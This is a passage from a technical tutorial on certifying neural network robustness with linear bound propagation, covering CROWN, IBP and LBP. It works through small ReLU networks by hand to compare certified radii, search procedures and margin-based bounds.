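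LBP has to bound the two neurons before it takes into account that the output subtracts the second from the first. For the lower bound on the output, it subtracts the second neuron's upper line, $(z+1)/2 + 2$, from the first neuron's lower line, $z + 2$. The difference is $(z-1)/2$, so LBP's lower bound on the output is $-1$.

### A network worked through by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, one hidden layer of two ReLU neurons and two classes, $c$ and $t$. It has no biases:

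$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad h_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_i),$$

$$f_c = 2h_1 - h_2, \qquad f_t = h_1.$$

At the example $x_0 = (1, 0.5)$, the hidden inputs are $z_1 = 1.5$ and $z_2 = 0.5$. The scores are $f_c = 2.5$ and $f_t = 1.5$, so the network predicts class $c$. In the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon = 0.4$ around $x_0$, $x_1$ ranges over $[0.6, 1.4]$ and $x_2$ over $[0.1, 0.9]$.

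**Pre-activation bounds.** The coefficients of $z_1$ are $(1, 1)$ and those of $z_2$ are $(1, -1)$. Both have an $\ell_1$ norm of 2, so each range extends $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$ on either side of its centre:

$$z_1 \in [1.5 - 0.8,\; 1.5 + 0.8] = [0.7,\; 2.3], \qquad z_2 \in [0.5 - 0.8,\; 0.5 + 0.8] = [-0.3,\; 1.3].$$

**Lines.** The first neuron is always active, so $h_1 = z_1$ exactly. The second is unstable. Its upper line has slope $1.3/(1.3 + 0.3) = 0.8125$ and intercept $0.8125 \times 0.3 = 0.24375$. Since 1.3 is larger than 0.3, the adaptive rule picks slope 1 for the lower line, which gives

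$$z_2 \;\le\; h_2 \;\le\; 0.8125\,z_2 + 0.24375.$$

**Lower bound on $f_c$.** The weight on $h_2$ is $-1$, so the lower bound uses the upper line:

$$\begin{aligned} f_c &\ge 2z_1 - (0.8125\,z_2 + 0.24375)\\ &= 2(x_1 + x_2) - 0.8125(x_1 - x_2) - 0.24375\\ &= 1.1875\,x_1 + 2.8125\,x_2 - 0.24375. \end{aligned}$$

At $x_0$ this function equals $1.1875 + 1.40625 - 0.24375 = 2.35$. The absolute coefficients add up to 4, so the minimum over the ball is

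$$2.35 - 0.4 \times 4 = 0.75.$$

**Upper bound on $f_c$.** Now the negative weight calls for the lower line:

$$f_c \le 2z_1 - z_2 = 2(x_1+x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = x_1 + 3x_2.$$

At $x_0$ this is 2.5, and the absolute coefficients again add up to 4, so the maximum is $2.5 + 1.6 = 4.1$.

The score $f_t = h_1$ equals $x_1 + x_2$ throughout this ball, so we need no relaxation to find its range, which is $1.5 \pm 0.8$, or $[0.7, 2.3]$.

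This network is small enough that we can compute the true range of $f_c$ over the ball directly. When $x_1 \ge x_2$, the second neuron is active and $f_c = x_1 + 3x_2$. Its smallest value in the ball is $0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9$, at $(0.6, 0.1)$, and its largest is $1.4 + 2.7 = 4.1$, at $(1.4, 0.9)$. When $x_1 < x_2$, the second neuron is inactive and $f_c = 2(x_1 + x_2)$, which stays between 2.4 and 3.6 in the ball. The true range is therefore $[0.9, 4.1]$.

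CROWN's upper bound is exact, and its lower bound is 0.15 too low. The whole error comes from the second neuron's upper line. At the worst input, $(0.6, 0.1)$, the neuron receives $z_2 = 0.5$ and outputs 0.5, but the line gives $0.8125 \times 0.5 + 0.24375 = 0.65$.

The lower bound on $f_c$ is 0.75, which is less than the upper bound on $f_t$, 2.3, so these bounds don't certify the prediction at $\varepsilon = 0.4$.

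With an $\ell_2$ ball of the same radius, both the pre-activation bounds and the final step use the $\ell_2$ norm of the coefficients. The range of $z_2$ shrinks to about $[-0.066, 1.066]$, and the lower bound on $f_c$ rises to about 1.217. The true minimum is about 1.235. The rise in the lower bound is expected because the $\ell_2$ ball lies inside the $\ell_\infty$ ball.

### Why CROWN beats IBP on this network

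IBP starts from the same pre-activation bounds. It then puts $h_1$ in $[0.7, 2.3]$ and $h_2$ in $[0, 1.3]$, and combines the worst ends:

$$f_c \ge 2(0.7) - 1.3 = 0.1, \qquad f_c \le 2(2.3) - 0 = 4.6.$$

Its range is $[0.1, 4.6]$, which is wider than CROWN's at both ends. As in the earlier one-input example, no single input produces either value. A score of 0.1 would need $x_1$ to be 0.6 for the first neuron and 1.4 for the second. A score of 4.6 would need the input $(1.4, 0.9)$ with $h_2$ equal to zero, but $h_2$ is 0.5 at that input.

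CROWN avoids most of this because it adds up each input's effects before finding the worst case. In the lower bound, $x_1$ contributes $+2$ through the first neuron and $-0.8125$ through the second. Raising $x_1$ raises both neurons, and their effects on the score partly cancel, leaving a coefficient of 1.1875. IBP treats the two effects as if both could be at their worst at the same time. If the second neuron were always active, IBP would let the score vary by 2.4 on each side of its centre, while CROWN would find the true figure of 1.6.

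The bounds also depend on the choice of lines. The following table compares the true range and the IBP bounds with the bounds from three slopes for the lower line of $h_2$, keeping the upper line fixed.

| Method | Lower bound on $f_c$ | Upper bound on $f_c$ |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Backward pass, lower line with slope 0 | 0.75 | 4.6 |
| Fast-Lin, slope 0.8125 | 0.75 | 4.194 |
| CROWN, adaptive slope 1 | 0.75 | 4.1 |
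| True range | 0.9 | 4.1 |

The lower bound is the same for all three slopes because it doesn't use the lower line of $h_2$. The upper bound does, and with slope 0 it is no better than the IBP bound.

### When IBP beats CROWN

With the adaptive slopes, CROWN can give looser bounds than IBP, even though it keeps more information. Suppose the network above had a third class whose score was $h_2$ alone. IBP would give this score a lower bound of 0, which is correct because a ReLU neuron never outputs a negative number. CROWN would use the lower line $z_2$ and get a lower bound of $-0.3$.

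Lyu and colleagues explain when this can happen by showing that IBP is a special case of CROWN in which every line is flat, with the lower line at $\sigma(l)$ and the upper line at $\sigma(u)$. Because the slopes are zero, every coefficient becomes zero at the first hidden layer that the backward pass reaches, leaving only constants. In the worked example, using $0.7 \le h_1 \le 2.3$ and $0 \le h_2 \le 1.3$ gives IBP's range of $[0.1, 4.6]$.

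The *Fastened CROWN* result on closer lines therefore implies that CROWN's bounds are at least as tight as IBP's if CROWN's lines are everywhere at least as close to the activation function as IBP's flat lines. The chord above an unstable ReLU neuron always meets this condition, because it never rises above $u$ on the interval. The lower line meets it only with slope 0, because any positive slope takes the line below zero for negative inputs, where IBP's flat line stays at zero. Xu and colleagues likewise note that slope 0 makes the relaxation provably tighter than IBP.

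With these lines, which Lyu and colleagues call the tight strategy, they prove an ordering that holds for every network. IBP is the loosest. LBP and CROWN-IBP are both at least as tight as IBP, CROWN-LBP is at least as tight as either of them, and CROWN is at least as tight as CROWN-LBP. (CROWN-LBP uses LBP for the hidden layers and a full backward pass from the last.)

The effect can be enormous on networks that someone has trained to have good IBP bounds. Lyu and colleagues took such a CIFAR-10 classifier and computed bounds at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. They report the share of images that each method fails to certify. Subtracting from 100% gives the certified accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly with a certificate:

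| Method | Adaptive slopes | Slope 0 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 29.90% | 29.90% |
| CROWN-IBP | 14.34% | 29.99% |
| LBP | 0% | 29.95% |
| CROWN-LBP | 0.01% | 30.02% |

With adaptive slopes, LBP's average lower bound on the correct class's lead over the other classes was about $-246{,}000$, compared with 2.1 for IBP. An error this large probably builds up through the layers. A lower line that dips below zero widens the next layer's pre-activation bounds, which makes more neurons unstable and loosens their lines.

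The table omits CROWN itself, which ran out of memory on the GPU and took about half an hour per image on a CPU. The evidence for this network therefore covers only related methods that need less computation. However, other researchers had already found that CROWN often gives very loose bounds on IBP-trained networks.

Even with slope 0, the gain over IBP is only 0.12 percentage points. According to Lyu and colleagues, the gain is small because most neurons in an IBP-trained network are inactive over the whole ball, and CROWN and IBP use identical lines for those neurons. In a normally trained network, more than 95% of the neurons were unstable, which leaves CROWN much more room to improve on IBP.

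On the normally trained MNIST classifier, however, the adaptive slopes usually gave tighter bounds than slope 0, as they do for the upper bound on $f_c$ above. Slope 0 is the safer choice if the aim is never to do worse than IBP, but other slopes often certify more.

### From layered networks to computation graphs

Theorem 3.2 covers networks in which each layer feeds only the next one, but many modern networks have other connections. In a residual network, for example, a block's input is also added to its output, so the same values reach the class scores both through the block and around it. Before 2020, researchers extended CROWN to each such design with a new derivation and new code.

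Xu and colleagues replaced these with one algorithm, released as the software library auto_LiRPA (automatic linear relaxation based perturbation analysis). The library represents a network as a computation graph, in which each node is an operation, such as a matrix product or an activation function, and arrows show which results each operation uses. The graph may branch and rejoin but may not contain loops.

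Each node $i$ holds a matrix of coefficients $A_i$, and the algorithm keeps the following inequality true throughout:

$$f(x) \;\le\; \sum_i A_i\,h_i(x) + d,$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the value that node $i$ computes. (A second set of coefficients does the same for the lower bound.) At the start, the output node's matrix is the identity and all the others are zero, so the inequality merely bounds the output by itself. The algorithm then removes one node at a time. It replaces $A_i h_i(x)$ with a linear bound in terms of the node's own inputs, adds the new coefficients to whatever those inputs already hold, and sets $A_i$ to zero.

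When routes through the network rejoin, the algorithm must process the nodes in the right order. For each node, it counts the later operations that have not yet sent coefficients back, and it processes the node only when that count reaches zero. In the residual network, it therefore adds the coefficients from the skip connection and the block before choosing which line to use, because the choice depends on the sign of the total. Opposite effects along different routes can then cancel, as they do in a layered network.

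When the algorithm stops, only the nodes with no inputs still hold coefficients. Xu and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that the result is a valid linear bound. The design resembles backpropagation, the standard method for computing a network's gradients. In both cases, the user writes only the forward computation, and the software works backwards through the graph automatically.

Xu and colleagues list a bounding rule for each type of operation. Affine operations, which multiply by weights and add biases, pass coefficients back exactly, while activation functions and products apply the sign rule to their bounding lines or planes. A new activation function requires only its own bounding lines, and the rest of the algorithm stays the same.

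The nonlinear operations still need pre-activation bounds. Running the whole algorithm from every node where these bounds are needed would generalise CROWN, but it can take a great deal of computation in a large graph. The library can instead get the bounds from IBP or from linear functions that it carries forwards, much as LBP does, and run the backward pass only from the output.

The library also separates the linear bounds from the set of permitted inputs, so the perturbation need not be an $\ell_p$ ball. Xu and colleagues give the example of an attacker who may replace up to $\delta$ words of a sentence with listed synonyms. A linear bound is then a sum with one term per word, and its minimum comes from a short recursion. Let $g_{i,j}$ be the smallest value for the first $i$ words when the attacker has replaced $j$ of them. Then

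$$g_{i,j} = \min\Big(g_{i-1,j} + a_i\cdot e(w_i),\;\; g_{i-1,j-1} + \min_{w'} a_i\cdot e(w')\Big),$$

where $e(w)$ is the list of numbers that represents a word, $a_i$ holds the coefficients for position $i$, and $w'$ runs over the synonyms of $w_i$. The first option keeps the word and the second replaces it. The lower bound is the smallest $g_{i,j}$ for the full sentence with $j \le \delta$, and it takes the place of the dual-norm formula.

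The choice of bounding method made a large difference for a normally trained transformer that classified sentences as positive or negative. The model was correct on 82.0% of the test sentences. When the attacker could replace one word, IBP certified 0.6% of the sentences, forward linear bounds certified 60.6%, and forward bounds followed by a backward pass from the output certified 65.0%. With six replacements, the figures were 0.6%, 35.0% and 38.7%.

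The same methods failed on an LSTM, an older type of language network that reads a sentence one word at a time. With a single replacement, IBP again certified 0.6% of the sentences, and both linear methods certified none. The algorithm can produce a sound bound for almost any architecture, but the bound may be too loose to certify anything on a network not trained for certification.

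## Reading the certified radius from the gap between classes

At $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the worked example gave a lower bound of 0.75 on the predicted class's score and an upper bound of 2.3 on its rival's. The two ranges overlap, so these bounds don't certify the prediction. As $\varepsilon$ decreases, both ranges shrink towards the scores at $x_0$, 2.5 and 1.5, and eventually stop overlapping. CROWN searches for the $\varepsilon$ at which this happens, which is the certified radius.

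### The output-bound gap

For a perturbation size $\varepsilon$, let $L_c(\varepsilon)$ be the lower bound on the score of the predicted class $c$, and let $U_t(\varepsilon)$ be the upper bound on the score of a rival class $t$. The gap for that rival is

$$g_t(\varepsilon) = L_c(\varepsilon) - U_t(\varepsilon).$$

The output-bound gap is the smallest of these over all rivals, or equivalently $L_c$ minus the largest $U_t$. If it is positive, then for every input $x$ in the ball and every rival $t$,

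$$f_c(x) \;\ge\; L_c(\varepsilon) \;>\; U_t(\varepsilon) \;\ge\; f_t(x).$$

Class $c$ therefore has the highest score everywhere in the ball, so the prediction cannot change. The proof requires only that the bounds be valid, so it also holds for bounds from IBP or Fast-Lin.

Zhang and colleagues define the certified radius in two steps, first for each rival and then for all of them together:

$$\varepsilon_t = \max\{\varepsilon : g_t(\varepsilon) > 0\}, \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{cert}} = \min_{t \ne c}\, \varepsilon_t.$$

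The radius $\varepsilon_t$ applies to a targeted attack, in which the attacker wants the network to output class $t$, while the minimum over all wrong classes applies to an untargeted attack, in which any wrong class will do. The class with the smallest $\varepsilon_t$ may not be the runner-up at $x_0$, because a class with a lower score can have a smaller radius if its upper bound rises quickly with $\varepsilon$.

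The radii quoted earlier from the CROWN paper, such as 0.00997 for the four-layer MNIST network, are averages of $\varepsilon_t$ with one randomly chosen rival class per image, as in the Fast-Lin experiments. The radii against all nine rivals may therefore be smaller.

### The gap in the worked example

In the example network, the score of class $c$ is $2h_1 - h_2$ and the score of class $t$ is $h_1$. The input to the second neuron ranges over $0.5 \pm 2\varepsilon$, so both neurons stay active as long as $\varepsilon \le 0.25$. Both scores are then linear, with $f_c = x_1 + 3x_2$ and $f_t = x_1 + x_2$. The dual-norm formula gives

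$$L_c = 2.5 - 4\varepsilon, \qquad U_t = 1.5 + 2\varepsilon, \qquad g_t = 1 - 6\varepsilon.$$

The gap reaches zero at $\varepsilon = 1/6$, or about 0.167, which is the certified radius from these bounds.

Past $\varepsilon = 0.25$ the second neuron is unstable, and $L_c$ depends on its upper line. That line has slope $s = (0.5+2\varepsilon)/(4\varepsilon)$, which gives $L_c = 2.75 - 5\varepsilon$ and a gap of $1.25 - 7\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$ the gap is $-1.55$, which matches $0.75 - 2.3$.

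### What a zero or negative gap means

The condition $g_t > 0$ is strict because in a tie the prediction would depend on the software's tie-breaking rule. As a result, there is no largest passing value. In the example, every $\varepsilon$ below 1/6 passes and 1/6 itself fails, so the "max" in the definition is a limit that the passing values approach. The certificate covers every input at a distance of less than 1/6.

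Some papers use a weak inequality instead. Lyu and colleagues require only $L_c \ge U_t$, and *AuthNet* looks for the largest $\varepsilon$ at which the gap is zero. The difference is numerically negligible because a search finds the radius only to within some tolerance. A zero gap still guarantees that no rival overtakes class $c$, and a tie is possible only if the same input attains both bounds. At $\varepsilon = 1/6$ in the example, $f_c$ reaches its minimum of 11/6 at $(5/6, 1/3)$, while $f_t$ reaches its maximum of 11/6 at the opposite corner, $(7/6, 2/3)$, so no input in that ball produces a tie.

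When the gap is negative, the ball may or may not contain an adversarial example. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$ the gap is $-1.55$, yet class $c$ has the highest score everywhere in the ball. At $\varepsilon = 0.6$ the gap is $-2.95$, and the ball contains an adversarial example at $(1, -0.1)$, where class $c$ scores 0.7 and class $t$ scores 0.9.

The size of the gap alone is also a poor measure of robustness. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 10 multiplies every score and every gap by 10 but leaves the predictions and the certified radius unchanged. Comparing examples or networks therefore requires the $\varepsilon$ at which the gap reaches zero.

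### Why CROWN has to search for the radius

In the bound $L_c = a \cdot x_0 + b - \varepsilon\|a\|_q$, both $a$ and $b$ depend on $\varepsilon$, so we can't find where the gap is zero by solving a linear equation. They are computed from the lines that bound each neuron, and those lines change with $\varepsilon$ because the pre-activation bounds do. Zhang and colleagues say this makes it difficult to write the gap explicitly in terms of $\varepsilon$.

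The formula in this example is unusually simple. It changes only once, when the second neuron becomes unstable, and it remains linear because the $\varepsilon$ in the denominator of $s$ happens to cancel. With an $\ell_2$ ball, the same network's formula contains $\sqrt{8+2s^2}$ once that neuron is unstable. In a network with thousands of neurons, each can become unstable at its own value of $\varepsilon$, and the slopes in later layers are ratios of bounds that themselves contain ratios from earlier layers.

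For any given $\varepsilon$, though, the gap is quick to compute. Zhang and colleagues and Weng and colleagues therefore use a binary search, which works as follows:

1. Pick a starting value of $\varepsilon$ and a tolerance.
2. At that $\varepsilon$, compute the pre-activation bounds layer by layer, choose the lines, and compute the bounds on the class scores.
3. If the gap is positive, record $\varepsilon$ as certified and try a larger value. Otherwise try a smaller one.
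4. Once one value has passed and a larger one has failed, test the midpoint between them, and keep halving the interval in this way.
5. Stop when the interval is narrower than the tolerance, or after a fixed number of tests, and return the largest value that passed.

On the example network, starting at 0.4 and halving until a value passes, the search runs like this:

| Test | $\varepsilon$ | Gap | Result |
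|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −1.55 | fail |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | fail |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | pass |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.1 | pass |
| 5 | 0.175 | −0.05 | fail |
| 6 | 0.1625 | 0.025 | pass |
| 7 | 0.16875 | −0.0125 | fail |

After seven tests, the search would return 0.1625 rather than the last value tested, which failed. Ten more tests would narrow the interval by a factor of about a thousand. Each test repeats all of step 2, because lines chosen for one $\varepsilon$ may be invalid for a larger one and needlessly loose for a smaller one.

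Binary search is not the only option. Weng and colleagues note that Wong and Kolter use Newton's method instead.

### Why the answer is valid even if the gap is not monotone

Binary search normally assumes that if a value fails, all larger values fail too. This holds for an exact verifier, because if a ball contains an adversarial example, so does every larger ball around the same point. Weng and colleagues describe how binary search with an exact solver such as Reluplex finds the true robust radius. The assumption can fail for CROWN, because the gap it computes can rise as the ball grows.

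This can't make the certificate unsound. If the test passes at $\varepsilon$, the prediction is constant on the whole ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x_0$, which contains every smaller ball around $x_0$. The smaller balls are therefore certified too, even if the test fails when run on them directly. However, the search can stop too early and miss a larger $\varepsilon$ that would have passed.

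The adaptive slope is one possible cause of this. It jumps between 0 and 1 if the larger of $u$ and $|l|$ switches from one to the other as $\varepsilon$ grows. This never happens in the first hidden layer, where the pre-activation bounds are the neuron's value at $x_0$ plus or minus a multiple of $\varepsilon$, so their midpoint is fixed. In later layers the midpoint can move.

A small network with one input and two hidden layers shows the effect. Let $x_0 = 0$ and

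$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1), \qquad p = \mathrm{ReLU}(1-h), \qquad q = \mathrm{ReLU}(h),$$

$$f_c = p + 0.5, \qquad f_t = 0.2\,q.$$

At $x_0$ the scores are 1.5 and 0. For $\varepsilon \ge 1$, the largest value $h$ can take is $\varepsilon - 1$, so $U_t = 0.2(\varepsilon-1)$ and the input to $p$ lies between $2-\varepsilon$ and 1. Past $\varepsilon = 2$ the neuron $p$ is unstable. The adaptive rule gives it slope 1 up to $\varepsilon = 3$, where $u = |l| = 1$, and slope 0 after that. With slope 1, $L_c = 2.5 - \varepsilon$. With slope 0, $L_c = 0.5$. The gap is therefore

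$$g_t(\varepsilon) = \begin{cases} 2.7 - 1.2\,\varepsilon & \text{for } 1 \le \varepsilon \le 3,\\ 0.7 - 0.2\,\varepsilon & \text{for } \varepsilon > 3.\end{cases}$$

It falls to zero at $\varepsilon = 2.25$, keeps falling to $-0.9$ at 3, then jumps to about $+0.1$ and falls to zero again at 3.5. The values of $\varepsilon$ that pass are those below 2.25 and those between 3 and 3.5.

A search that starts at 4 fails there, passes at 2, fails at 3 and converges to 2.25. A search that starts at 3.2 passes immediately, continues upwards and converges to 3.5, which is the true robust radius because the two scores tie at $x = 3.5$. Both answers are valid certificates. The pass at 3.2 also certifies the ball of radius 2.5, even though the test fails on that ball.

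With several rivals, searching for each $\varepsilon_t$ separately can give a larger certified radius. Suppose a second rival in this network passed for every $\varepsilon$ up to 2.8. The first rival fails for every $\varepsilon$ above 2.25 and up to 2.8, so no value in that range passes for both. But separate searches could find radii of 3.5 for the first rival and 2.8 for the second, and the smaller radius, 2.8, is a valid certificate against both.

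The jump comes from the slope rule, and fixing the lower slope of every unstable neuron at 0 removes it. As an interval $[l,u]$ widens, the chord above the ReLU moves up and the lower line never does. The relaxation for a larger ball therefore contains the relaxation for a smaller one, and the argument behind Lyu and colleagues' result on closer lines implies that the gap cannot rise with $\varepsilon$. In this network, slope 0 also gives the full radius of 3.5. On other networks it may give a smaller radius than the adaptive rule, and a precaution that avoids this risk is to keep the adaptive slopes and test a few values of $\varepsilon$ above the one the search returns.

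### Bounding the difference between two scores

The gap in the worked example reaches zero at $\varepsilon = 1/6$ because the two scores are bounded separately. Relaxation error doesn't contribute, since both neurons are active up to $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and CROWN's bounds on the two scores are exact there. Even a complete verifier would certify no radius above 1/6 if it computed the range of each score separately and compared the ranges.

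The loss comes from comparing bounds that assume different changes to the inputs. The lower bound on $f_c$ assumes that both inputs fall by $\varepsilon$, while the upper bound on $f_t$ assumes that both rise by $\varepsilon$, which can't happen at the same time. At $(5/6, 1/3)$, where $f_c$ is lowest for $\varepsilon = 1/6$, $f_t$ has also fallen, to 7/6, and class $c$ still leads by 2/3.

Both Weng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues point out a stronger test, which is to bound the difference $f_c - f_t$ directly. The last layer is linear, so the difference is itself a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs:

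$$f_c(x) - f_t(x) = \big(W^{(m)}_{c,:} - W^{(m)}_{t,:}\big)\,h^{(m-1)} + b^{(m)}_c - b^{(m)}_t.$$

The verifier replaces the last layer with this single row and bias, then runs the usual backward pass to get a lower bound, called the margin bound $M_t(\varepsilon)$. If $M_t(\varepsilon) > 0$ for every rival, the prediction is constant on the ball. The binary search stays the same, with $M_t$ in place of $g_t$. Weng and colleagues use this form in their pseudocode for Fast-Lin.

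With CROWN's lines, the margin bound is never worse than the gap. Suppose a neuron has coefficient $\alpha$ in $f_c$ and $\beta$ in $f_t$. Bounding the classes separately adds the minimum of $\alpha h$ to the minimum of $-\beta h$, while the margin bound uses the minimum of $(\alpha - \beta)h$. The minimum of a sum is at least the sum of the minima, so the margin bound is at least as high. The same reasoning applies at each layer and at the final step over the ball, provided both calculations use the same pair of lines for each neuron. CROWN meets this condition because it chooses the lines from the pre-activation bounds alone.

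The stronger test also takes little extra computation. The pre-activation bounds do not depend on which classes the verifier compares, so it computes them once for each $\varepsilon$. It can then stack one difference row per rival class and propagate them all backward through the network together.

In the example, the difference is $h_1 - h_2$, because one of the two copies of $h_1$ in $f_c$ cancels. While both neurons are active, it equals $2x_2$, whose minimum is $1 - 2\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon \ge 0.25$ the second neuron needs its upper line, $s z_2 + s(2\varepsilon - 0.5)$, so

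$$\begin{aligned} h_1 - h_2 &\ge z_1 - s z_2 - s(2\varepsilon - 0.5)\\ &= (1-s)\,x_1 + (1+s)\,x_2 - s(2\varepsilon-0.5).\end{aligned}$$

At $x_0$ the first two terms come to $1.5 - 0.5s$. The coefficients are both non-negative and add up to 2, so the minimum over the ball is

$$M_t = 1.5 - 0.5s - s(2\varepsilon - 0.5) - 2\varepsilon = 1.5 - 2\varepsilon - 2\varepsilon s.$$

Since $2\varepsilon s = 0.25 + \varepsilon$, this simplifies to

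$$M_t(\varepsilon) = 1.25 - 3\varepsilon.$$

The margin bound reaches zero at $\varepsilon = 5/12$, or about 0.417. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the margin bound is $+0.05$, so the prediction is certified even though the separate gap is $-1.55$. Both tests use the same network, ball and lines around each neuron.

### Five radii for one example

IBP can also bound the difference between the scores directly. When it bounds the scores separately, its lower bound on $f_c$ is $2(1.5 - 2\varepsilon) - (0.5 + 2\varepsilon) = 2.5 - 6\varepsilon$ and its upper bound on $f_t$ is $1.5 + 2\varepsilon$, so the gap is $1 - 8\varepsilon$. When it bounds the difference $h_1 - h_2$, its lower bound is $(1.5 - 2\varepsilon) - (0.5 + 2\varepsilon) = 1 - 4\varepsilon$.

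The true radius is 0.5. The smallest lead of class $c$ anywhere in the ball is $1 - 2\varepsilon$, which occurs where $x_2$ is lowest. This lead reaches zero at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, where the scores tie at the input $(1, 0)$, and lowering $x_2$ any further puts class $t$ ahead.

| Method | Bound near its zero | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| IBP, separate scores | $1 - 8\varepsilon$ | 0.125 |
| CROWN, separate scores | $1 - 6\varepsilon$ | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 |
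| IBP, difference | $1 - 4\varepsilon$ | 0.25 |
| CROWN, difference | $1.25 - 3\varepsilon$ | 5/12 ≈ 0.417 |
| True robust radius | $1 - 2\varepsilon$ | 0.5 |

IBP on the difference works better here than CROWN on separate scores, even though CROWN's bounds on the individual scores are tighter. Both scores depend heavily on $h_1$, so comparing their ranges separately loses more precision than IBP does by ignoring shared inputs. On other networks, the difference test helps more when the two scores tend to rise and fall together. It gains nothing if one score always falls when the other rises, as in the one-input network above, where the separate gap and the margin bound are equal for every $\varepsilon$.

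A published certified radius is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which test produced it. A definition in terms of $L_c$ and $U_t$ doesn't show which test was used, because Weng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both define the radius that way first and then mention bounding the score difference directly as an improvement.

### Cases with a formula

A linear classifier has no hidden layers and so needs no search. Let $w$ be the difference between the two classes' weight rows, and let $\Delta$ be the lead of class $c$ over class $t$ at $x_0$. The margin bound is exactly $\Delta - \varepsilon\|w\|_q$, and the radius against class $t$ is

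$$\varepsilon_t = \frac{\Delta}{\|w\|_q}.$$

There is no relaxation error, so this is also the true radius against that class.

Fast-Lip, which Weng and colleagues introduced alongside Fast-Lin, extends this formula to ReLU networks. It replaces $\|w\|_q$ with an upper bound $K$ on the norm of the gradient of $f_c - f_t$ throughout the ball of radius $\varepsilon$. The lead can then fall by at most $K$ per unit of distance, which certifies a radius of $\min(\Delta/K,\, \varepsilon)$. Fast-Lip computes $K$ from the worst case of each gradient component over all the states the unstable neurons might be in.

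In the worked example at $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the gradient of $h_1 - h_2$ is $(0, 2)$ if the second neuron is active and $(1, 1)$ if it is inactive. Both gradients have an $\ell_1$ norm of 2. Fast-Lip takes the largest value of each entry to form $(1, 2)$, which gives $K = 3$ and a radius of 1/3, compared with 5/12 from CROWN's margin bound.

Whether Fast-Lin or Fast-Lip gives the larger radius can depend on the norm. On the small MNIST network from the first section, Weng and colleagues found that Fast-Lip's average radius was smaller than Fast-Lin's in the $\ell_\infty$ norm (0.0270 against 0.0309) but larger in the $\ell_1$ norm (4.86 against 3.93). Both are valid lower bounds on the true radius, so a user who runs both methods can keep the larger bound for each image.

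### Finding a radius and testing a fixed size

Benchmarks usually skip the search. They fix one $\varepsilon$ for all examples, run the test once on each, and report the certified accuracy.

*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for writing and verifying neural networks in Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check. One demonstration tests a linear classifier of small handwritten digits at $\varepsilon = 0.02$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The classifier gets 349 of 360 test images right and the checker certifies 318 of them, so the accuracy is 96.9% and the certified accuracy is 88.3%. If the check bounds the difference between scores directly, it is exact for a linear classifier, and each of the 31 correctly classified but uncertified images has an input within 0.02 that ties or changes the prediction.

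With hidden layers, a failed test can again mean either that the property is false or that the bounds are too loose to prove it. George and colleagues also ran 30 MNIST problems in the format of VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verifiers. Each problem pairs a network with a file that states the property to prove. Inside Lean, IBP proved none of the 30 and CROWN proved 6. A separate program that optimises the slopes of CROWN's lower lines succeeded on 13, although its bounds don't count as proved in the framework until Lean has checked them. At least some of CROWN's 24 failures therefore seem to come from loose bounds.

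A fixed test takes one run per image, while a search takes perhaps ten or twenty, but the test shows only whether the image passes at the chosen size. An image that passes at 0.02 might have a certified radius of 0.021 or 0.2. With the radii from a search, one can get a valid certified accuracy at any chosen $\varepsilon$ by counting the correctly classified images whose radius exceeds it. The count may differ slightly from the result of direct tests if the gap is not monotone, because an image whose search stopped early may pass a direct test at a larger $\varepsilon$, and an image with a large radius may fail at a smaller one.

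The average certified radius and the number of images certified at a fixed radius can also rank networks differently. Suppose one network has certified radii of 0.01 and 0.19 on two images, and another has 0.06 on both. The first has the larger average radius, 0.10 against 0.06, but in a fixed test at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ it gets a certificate for only one image, while the second gets one for both.

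## How the certified radius compares with the true robust region

In the worked example, CROWN's margin bound certified a radius of 5/12, while the true robust radius is 1/2. The gap is usually much larger on trained networks. In experiments from 2018, the smallest perturbations that attacks found were roughly 4 to 16 times as large as the radii CROWN certified. The gap starts with errors at unstable neurons, which grow with the perturbation ball and accumulate across layers. CROWN adds these errors together as if every neuron could reach its worst case at once.

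### Larger balls make the bounds looser

CROWN's margin bound is exact when no neuron is unstable. In the worked example, this holds up to $\varepsilon = 0.25$. Beyond that, the bound is below the true minimum margin by $\varepsilon - 0.25$. The bound reaches zero at $\varepsilon = 5/12$, but the predicted class still leads by at least 1/6 everywhere in the ball of that radius.

The error grows because the upper line moves away from the ReLU. Suppose a neuron's input equals $c$ at the example and has pre-activation bounds $c \pm \rho$, with $\rho > |c|$ so that the neuron is unstable. The largest distance between the ReLU and the chord above it is

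$$\frac{-lu}{u-l} = \frac{\rho^2 - c^2}{2\rho}.$$

This is zero when the neuron first becomes unstable and approaches $\rho/2$ as the interval widens. For the second neuron in the worked example, it is 0.24 at $\varepsilon = 0.4$, 0.375 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 0.94 at $\varepsilon = 1$.

A larger ball therefore makes more neurons unstable and loosens the linear bounds on those that were already unstable. In the first hidden layer, $\rho$ grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$. It usually grows faster in later layers, because their pre-activation bounds also include the errors from earlier layers.

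### Errors compound with depth

A small example shows how quickly this can happen. Consider a block of two ReLU neurons and a skip connection that takes a number $y$ and returns

$$3\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(y) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-y)\big) - 2y.$$

Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(y) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-y)$ always equals $y$, the block returns its input unchanged. Now let $y$ range over $[-R, R]$. Both neurons are unstable, and CROWN's adaptive rule gives their lower lines slope 1. For the lower bound, CROWN replaces $\mathrm{ReLU}(y)$ with $y$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-y)$ with its upper line $(R-y)/2$, which gives

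$$3y - \tfrac{3}{2}(R - y) - 2y = 2.5y - 1.5R \;\ge\; -4R.$$

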